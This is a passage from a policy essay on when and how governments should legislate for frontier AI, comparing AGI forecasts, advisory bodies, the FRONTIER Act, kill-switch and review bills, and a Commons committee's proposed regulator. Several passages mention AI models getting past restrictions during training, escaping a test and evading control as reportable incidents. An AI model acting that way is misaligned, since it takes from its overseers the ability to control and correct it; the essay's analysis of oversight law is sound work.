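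Past errors give some reason to take the shorter forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, while AI experts underestimated progress, but by less than the public did. For example, experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predicted in April and May 2026 that the best 80 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published the Mythos result of just over 3 hours.

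Experts underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that they are underestimating how soon AGI will arrive, since the two may diverge as Naam describes. Some forecasts have also moved later. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was April 2027 in the summer of 2025 and has moved 16 months later in about a year. The median for the first general system was mid-2030 in February 2025 and is now more than two years later.

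### The dates side by side

Suppose that in December 2026 a national government could either start drafting a frontier AI law at once or first give an advisory body a year to study the issue. Suppose also that it takes two and a half years to get from drafting to enforceable powers, less than half the time the EU and the Online Safety Act needed. The government would have those powers in mid-2029 if it started drafting at once, or in mid-2030 if it waited for the study.

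| Forecast | Date | Powers in mid-2029 | Powers in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures authors) | 2027 | About 2 years late | About 3 years late |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | August 2028 | 10 months late | 22 months late |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | October 2032 | Over 3 years early | Over 2 years early |
| AGI (superforecasters) | 2047 | 18 years early | 17 years early |
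| AGI (experts) | 2050 | 21 years early | 20 years early |

In every row of the table, the year of study makes no difference to whether the powers come in time. If the AI Futures forecast is right, even a government that starts drafting today is too late. If the experts are right, it could study the question for a decade first. The year would change the outcome only if control stops being feasible between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

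The year of study still carries a risk, because nobody knows which forecast is right. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance that control stops being feasible before mid-2029, a 10 percent chance that this happens in the following year, and a 60 percent chance that it happens later or never. Then q, the chance that powers arrive in time, is at most 0.7 if drafting starts at once and at most 0.6 if the year of study comes first. Study might be worth that 0.1 reduction if it made the law much better.

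Lead time affects when a government gets its powers much more than a year of study does. At California's speed, a government that starts drafting at once would have powers at the end of 2027, or at the end of 2028 if it studies for a year first. At the EU's speed, the dates are March 2032 and March 2033, so the slower government would finish later even if it skipped the study. A government worried about short timelines would gain more from halving its lead time than from cancelling a year of research. It could also do the research while officials draft the bill, which would add no delay.

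### What short timelines imply

Short timelines support part of the advisory-first case. If the important events happen within two years, a body that can start in six months is much more useful than a law that takes five years. AISI was publishing useful evidence long before any statute on frontier AI would have taken effect. Detailed rules would also become outdated faster. The EU's first draft of the AI Act was outdated after twenty months, when ChatGPT was released, and progress was slower then than it is now. A list of dangerous capabilities that Parliament wrote in 2027 might be obsolete before anyone could enforce it.

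But an advisory-first plan has two steps, and short timelines leave no time for the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why institutions can't just speed up to keep pace with technology. When technology accelerates and the processes around it don't, the effect is the same as slowing those processes down. Its example is the American drug regulator, which took almost a month after Pfizer's trial results to hold a key meeting on the company's COVID vaccine, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, which the paper considers likely, a lead time of two and a half years would span as much change as 25 years do now.

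The most alarmed forecasters leave little or no time for ordinary legislation. Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. A law that moved as quickly as California's, introduced the day he wrote this, would take effect only at the end of that period. Lifland and his colleagues therefore call for developers to pause or slow down now, and for an international agreement afterwards.

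Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when no such researcher arrives in 2027. This is a useful test for AI institutions. A body without powers fails it if AI advances quickly, while a large regulator that legislators hurriedly designed around the models of 2026 may fail it if AI advances slowly, because the country could be left with that design for decades.

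### What long timelines imply

If AGI is more than twenty years away, much of the case for waiting applies again. A government could spend a year studying the question and two and a half years on the law, and still have most of two decades to correct it. The British embryo research authority began work seven years after the Warnock committee recommended it, and even a delay that long would be acceptable. Legislators would see more of how people use AI before they fixed definitions, and they would have less reason to fear that missing one parliamentary session would lose them their chance to act.

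The experts who expect AGI late still expect AI to cause serious harm before then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these chances by the 62 percent gives about 16 percent by 2031 and 31 percent by 2035. The panel thought errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes. Most of the risk lies after mid-2030, which favours waiting, but waiting means accepting a one-in-six chance of a disaster before then.

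The median expert and the median superforecaster on the same panel both gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected this early pointed to the EU's new power to demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, while those who expected it late argued that companies' voluntary restraint would replace state action. The typical panelist therefore expects governments to use strong powers about twenty years before AGI, which is roughly what the fourth advisory-first premise requires. But one restricted release would be much less than a working system of control, and the EU, which has the clearest power to order such a restriction, proposed its law in 2021 without waiting for the evidence.

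### Emergency law as a fallback

A defender of waiting can reply by citing the last line of the first table. The British government introduced the Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. If Parliament can act in a week when it has to, a lead time of two and a half years is a choice, and ministers could choose a shorter one once the danger is plain.

The six days overstate how quickly the law was made, because civil servants had already drafted much of the bill during years of planning for pandemic influenza. Ministers made the best-known restrictions of that spring, the lockdown rules in England, under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 rather than the new Act. The 1984 Act already gave them power to impose restrictions against infection.

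Haste also produced mistakes. When the Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges police brought under the Coronavirus Act, it found that every one was wrong. Police had used a power meant for potentially infectious people against people who were not suspected of being infectious. An emergency AI law would probably lead to more of these mistakes, since ministers would be giving officials new powers over an unfamiliar technology. An advisory body would help, because its staff would at least understand the AI systems.

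Emergency legislation is a reasonable fallback for reversible harm that builds up over weeks. A wave of AI-assisted fraud or repeated attacks on public services might fit that description. Ministers would see the damage grow, and a law passed in the second month would still prevent most of it. Britain had this kind of warning in March 2020, having watched Covid-19 spread through Italy for several weeks.

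Emergency legislation is a poor fallback for sudden harm. An attack that shuts down a power grid in an afternoon is over before Parliament can meet, so a new law can only help prevent the next one. If the harm is irreversible, a later law may not help at all. For example, no law can retrieve every copy of a dangerous model once its developer has published the files. If AISI's directors are right that clear signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun, ministers would also be asking Parliament for emergency powers while experts still disputed the evidence.

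Governments can act much faster with powers they already hold. The American export restrictions of June 2026 needed no new vote in Congress, but Anthropic had already released both models they covered.

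## Legal designs between advice and control

Legislators have options between creating an adviser and creating a full regulator. They can make companies disclose what they know and decide on controls later. They can also enact a power to stop a model, so that it is ready in an emergency, but let officials use it only in defined circumstances. By November 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced bills of both kinds, and a committee of MPs had proposed a stronger system for Britain. None of these proposals had become law, and the American bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

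### Compelling information

Some of the most detailed information powers are in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that Lori Trahan was rewriting in November. The July version covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of the model. Large developers would also have to summarise, usually every three months, the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

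Under this bill, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of understanding the facts if a model getting past its restrictions during training counts as a "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. The report would have gone to Washington, and the reporting clauses don't require anyone to warn a foreign government.

The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious" incident may exclude cases that a regulator would badly want to hear about. It covers incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or certain other harms. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out, legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added general-purpose models to the Act. A model that escapes from a test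 and harms nobody may therefore fall outside the definition.

A right to demand documents is of limited use to officials who don't know which documents exist. Employees often know, and Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts With Protecting Whistleblowers* describes legal protection for them as an early warning system. In June 2025, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues found in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that American AI workers had no dedicated protection and had to rely on patchy state laws. California's SB 53 later gave some protection to employees who report certain risks or violations.

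SB 53 also shows how legislators can narrow an information law before it passes. To address opponents' concerns, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation, so correcting that definition now requires another Act.

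Information powers address the information problem but give the government no power to act on what it learns. They can still help with the entrenchment problem, because ministers can't start drafting a law in response to a breach they don't know about.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

The FRONTIER Act also contains dormant powers to suspend or restrict a model, which the Secretary of Commerce could use only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

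Suppose an outside verifier finds that a new model can attack hospital computers and that its safeguards don't work. Under the bill, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it, the case would go like this:

1. The verifier refers the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must employ a verifier.
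2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it.
3. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order. It expires after 90 days, and renewal takes a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Congress receives every order.

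An order can cover training and internal use as well as release. This matters because the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both began inside OpenAI, though it isn't clear that either revealed a risk on the scale the bill requires. The power addresses the entrenchment problem because it is available before a model is in wide use. It relies on the bill's reporting and verification rules for evidence.

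The bill would also give legal force to if-then commitments, which AI companies make voluntarily. In these commitments, a company promises to apply a stated safeguard or hold a model back if the model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. Large developers would have to publish their risk thresholds, explain how test results affect their decision to deploy a model, and follow their own framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements.

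Under the AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the trigger is harm that has already happened, it is easy to certify but comes too late for the first victims. The bill's other main provision, which may be more useful, would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down completely. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, this requirement would generally apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. The requirement is close to what Collingridge meant by corrigibility,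 since a developer can build an off switch before anyone knows what it will be for, but it does nothing about copies that the public has already downloaded.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until the government establishes a federal agency to protect the public. Legislative delay would then hurt the industry, giving it a strong reason to want an agency soon, whereas under advisory-first policy the public bears the risk of delay. The history of embryo research suggests that such pressure can work, but in that case a majority of British MPs seemed ready to vote for a ban. Sanders and Casar can't make a comparable threat, because Trump could veto their bill.

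### How a trigger can fail

A dangerous model may fall below the threshold. Better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary only raise the 10²⁶ figure, not lower it. Suppose that the computing needed for a given capability halves every year. A dangerous model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, and its developer would fall outside the law without trying to avoid it. A developer couldn't avoid the threshold simply by splitting the work into stages, because later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

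The definition may also miss harm that is spread across many incidents. A thousand AI-run thefts of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage, but they wouldn't meet the definition unless they counted as a single incident. The bill is aimed at sudden disasters, whereas Collingridge's example was pollution from millions of cars.

The Secretary may not want to certify the trigger. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need her agreement, and the verifier can only refer a case. If the President opposes restrictions on AI, a Secretary he can dismiss at will may never find that a risk is imminent. Even a willing Secretary may struggle to show that a risk is imminent. AISI's directors warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun, and until they appeared, a developer could argue in court that the evidence was inconclusive.

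Companies can influence the trigger too. A developer that is about to cross a threshold in its own framework can change the framework, and has up to 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons. It also hires its own verifier. To limit the resulting bias, the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and revokes a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. But verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence would be their main penalty.

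The reporting deadline starts only when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which gives the developer some reason to investigate slowly. Delay is riskier when verifiers have access to the developer's records and employees have legal protection, which is a reason to enact the three measures together.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a legal provision on a set date unless legislators renew it. It guards against outdated rules such as the Locomotive Act's speed limits. An expiry date can apply to an order, as in the FRONTIER Act, or to the power to make orders.

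Letting the power itself expire is riskier. Congress has to reauthorise Section 702, a provision of American foreign surveillance law, from time to time. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress was deadlocked, although intelligence agencies expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027. A power to stop dangerous AI could lapse in the same way, without a majority ever deciding that it was unnecessary. A grace period like the one for surveillance would help.

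A sunset can also apply to a limit on government. Jay Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI models for three years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The states would then have regained their authority automatically, which would have mattered if the federal rules had proved too weak. A sunset deals with entrenchment better than a promise to review the law, because the restriction ends unless Congress votes to renew it.

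### A review with a deadline

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would have the government examine each covered model before release. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Substantially modified models would go through the same review.

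Suppose the Act is in force and a developer gives the NSA access to a model on 1 March. The agency has 30 days, until 31 March, to review it, and can extend the review once by another 30 days, until 30 April. If the agency finishes in time and recommends a safeguard, the developer generally has to put the safeguard in place before releasing the model. If the agency misses the deadline, the developer may release the model without waiting for the review.

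This last rule protects companies from an agency that never answers, but a shortage of staff could also cancel the agency's power. Three developers might submit models in the same week, or one might answer the agency's questions slowly, and the models would be released without a finished review. British law on embryo research has the opposite default, since a clinic needs a licence before it can start. That default is safer but gives the agency less reason to hurry. A possible compromise would be to pause the deadline while the agency waits for information from a developer.

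The longest possible review, sixty days, is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 40 percent during such a review, so testers would still be examining something close to the best current model. The bill addresses both halves of the dilemma, but only for dangers that a tester can find before release. The review would come too late for breaches during training, and it wouldn't cover harms that build up through ordinary use.

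Obernolte's June bill, by contrast, would give the federal testing centre, now CAISSI, a basis in law but no right to examine a model. The House Science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the $10 million or less that Congress provided for 2026. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

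A statute would make the centre harder for a President to abolish, but it wouldn't by itself stop the White House from directing the centre's staff. By November, the White House had reportedly asked staff to report to it informally. A statute wouldn't guarantee the centre's survival either, since the Office of Technology Assessment had one and still lost its budget.

The unanimous vote shows how much easier it is to agree on an adviser than on a regulator, but Obernolte doesn't seem to have thought an adviser was enough. Earlier that month he had published the Great American AI Act, which combined a centre issuing voluntary guidelines with compulsory incident reports, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By late July he had backed the FRONTIER Act and its emergency orders.

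### The Commons committee's regulator

The strongest official proposal in Britain came from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne. At its first hearing, on 13 October, MPs heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by four leading developers and then AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs had their report ready for printing four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

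The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law. Five concern knowledge: the government has no statutory right of access to models, nobody has to verify developers' claims independently, developers have no duty to produce safety evidence before release or to report incidents, and whistleblowers lack protection. Four concern control: weak restrictions on training and internal use, no power to halt deployment, too few safeguards for irreversible releases, and poor arrangements for liability and redress. The remaining gap is that no one has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. More testing can't settle this, because it depends on values as well as facts.

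The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could make developers have outsiders check their safety claims. It could also halt dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and shut down a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers would also face a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially.

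Developers told the MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But each company judges its own models against its own threshold, so this assurance means something different at each one. Former staff described contractual and financial deterrents to speaking up.

The table compares this regulator with the main American proposals.

| Proposal | Who could do what | When, and on what evidence | Problem addressed |
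|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act reports | Commerce Department receives incident reports | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief | Information |
| FRONTIER Act orders | Commerce Secretary suspends or restricts a model | On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Entrenchment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary orders a shutdown | After certain catastrophic incidents | Entrenchment |
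| American AI Security Act | NSA tests models and recommends safeguards | Before release, within 30 or 60 days | Both, for testable dangers |
| Obernolte's centre bill | Federal centre tests by consent | At any time, if developers agree | Information |
| Commons committee | New regulator pauses training or stops deployment | When a system exceeds limits that ministers set | Both |

The British proposal gives a regulator the widest powers, but those powers may be the hardest to use. US and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, and the MPs acknowledge that these firms are outside UK jurisdiction. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but a power to pause training would have little effect on a data centre in Texas unless the company valued its British customers enough to comply. The MPs still insist that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards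 at home, but twelve days later Burnham put the international agreement first.

### Whether AISI should be the regulator

The first argument for a separate regulator is that AISI depends on developers' goodwill. Developers explain their models to AISI's staff partly because those staff can't fine them. A tester that also decides on releases may also defend its own decisions and be slow to look for faults in a model it has approved. AISI has avoided this position from the beginning. In 2024 it emphasised that it would not designate any system as safe or hold responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. AISI also has a diplomatic role. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says it keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China and is in a delicate position as calls for regulation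 grow.

The case against separation is mostly about expertise and time. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who can work for developers. A new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group as AISI or rely on AISI's judgement. For this reason, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by a Labour supporter of a ban on superintelligence, called AISI "well positioned to become the regulator of choice". Ofcom already existed and still took almost a year and a half to start enforcing the Online Safety Act, and a new regulator with no staff is unlikely to be faster.

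The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The committee wants a single independent oversight body that can set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. One body would be easier for the public to deal with, but testing for bioweapon risks and handling complaints about biased software take very different skills.

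Keeping AISI separate from the regulator seems the better choice if the law requires AISI to pass on serious findings within days and the regulator to respond to them in writing. Without such duties, the regulator could remain unaware of a danger that AISI has found.

### Objections to early powers

Officials may misuse a power to stop AI models. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and a legal technology firm sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but, as Lau and colleagues note, reserved the right to reconsider.

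Supporters of a statute can reply that this happened without any dedicated AI power. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons, set an expiry date and put the burden of proof on the government. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act. This is a reasonable reply, but officials could still cite a different reason for restricting a model, such as export policy. The bill would also give its emergency power to the head of the department that administered the June controls.

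Shutting down a model would also hurt customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* warns that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses without an alternative system ready. In the earlier worked example, dormant powers were the best choice only while their burden stayed low, and such dependence increases it. An order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular users or uses, which would limit the damage. A supporter of the Kill Switch Act, quoted in Computer Weekly, praised its sponsors for confronting the problem "before a crisis forces the question". Businesses that know about a shutdown power in advance can also arrange a backup.

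Large companies may capture the regulator, so that it serves their interests. OpenAI has already drafted a federal framework that would write recent state laws into federal law, override the states, and strengthen the federal testing centre (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). A company can propose good rules, but it is unlikely to propose any that would seriously hurt its own business. High revenue thresholds exempt small firms, which reduces the danger that big rivals will use regulation against them.

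An advisory body can still be captured. Burges Salmon's *Large language models and generative AI* reports that in 2024 a House of Lords committee called for stronger governance and transparency at the AI Safety Institute to guard against capture. The institute had no powers. An adviser that needs developers' permission to work may be easier to influence than a regulator that doesn't.

Developers may also become less candid, which is the most serious drawback for an institution that depends on learning quickly. An engineer who mentions a strange test result to AISI today risks some embarrassment. If the same remark could stop a product launch, the company's lawyers would want to review it first. Confidential reporting helps, as does penalizing companies much more for hiding an incident than for reporting one, but neither is likely to restore informal conversation completely. Legislators would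 be accepting the loss of some voluntary disclosure in return for a better chance of finding out what developers conceal.

Early law may also aim at the wrong target, as the EU's definition of a serious incident and the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold show. Legislators can reduce this risk by defining a power mainly by the harm it is meant to prevent and letting a regulator tighten or loosen the technical details. They can also take evidence on a bill before they vote on it. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords proposed that a committee of both Houses do this for a draft AI bill, recalling his own work on the committee for the Communications Act 2003 (Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the debate). Such a committee would study the problem as an adviser does, but it would work from a specific text that Parliament could then pass.
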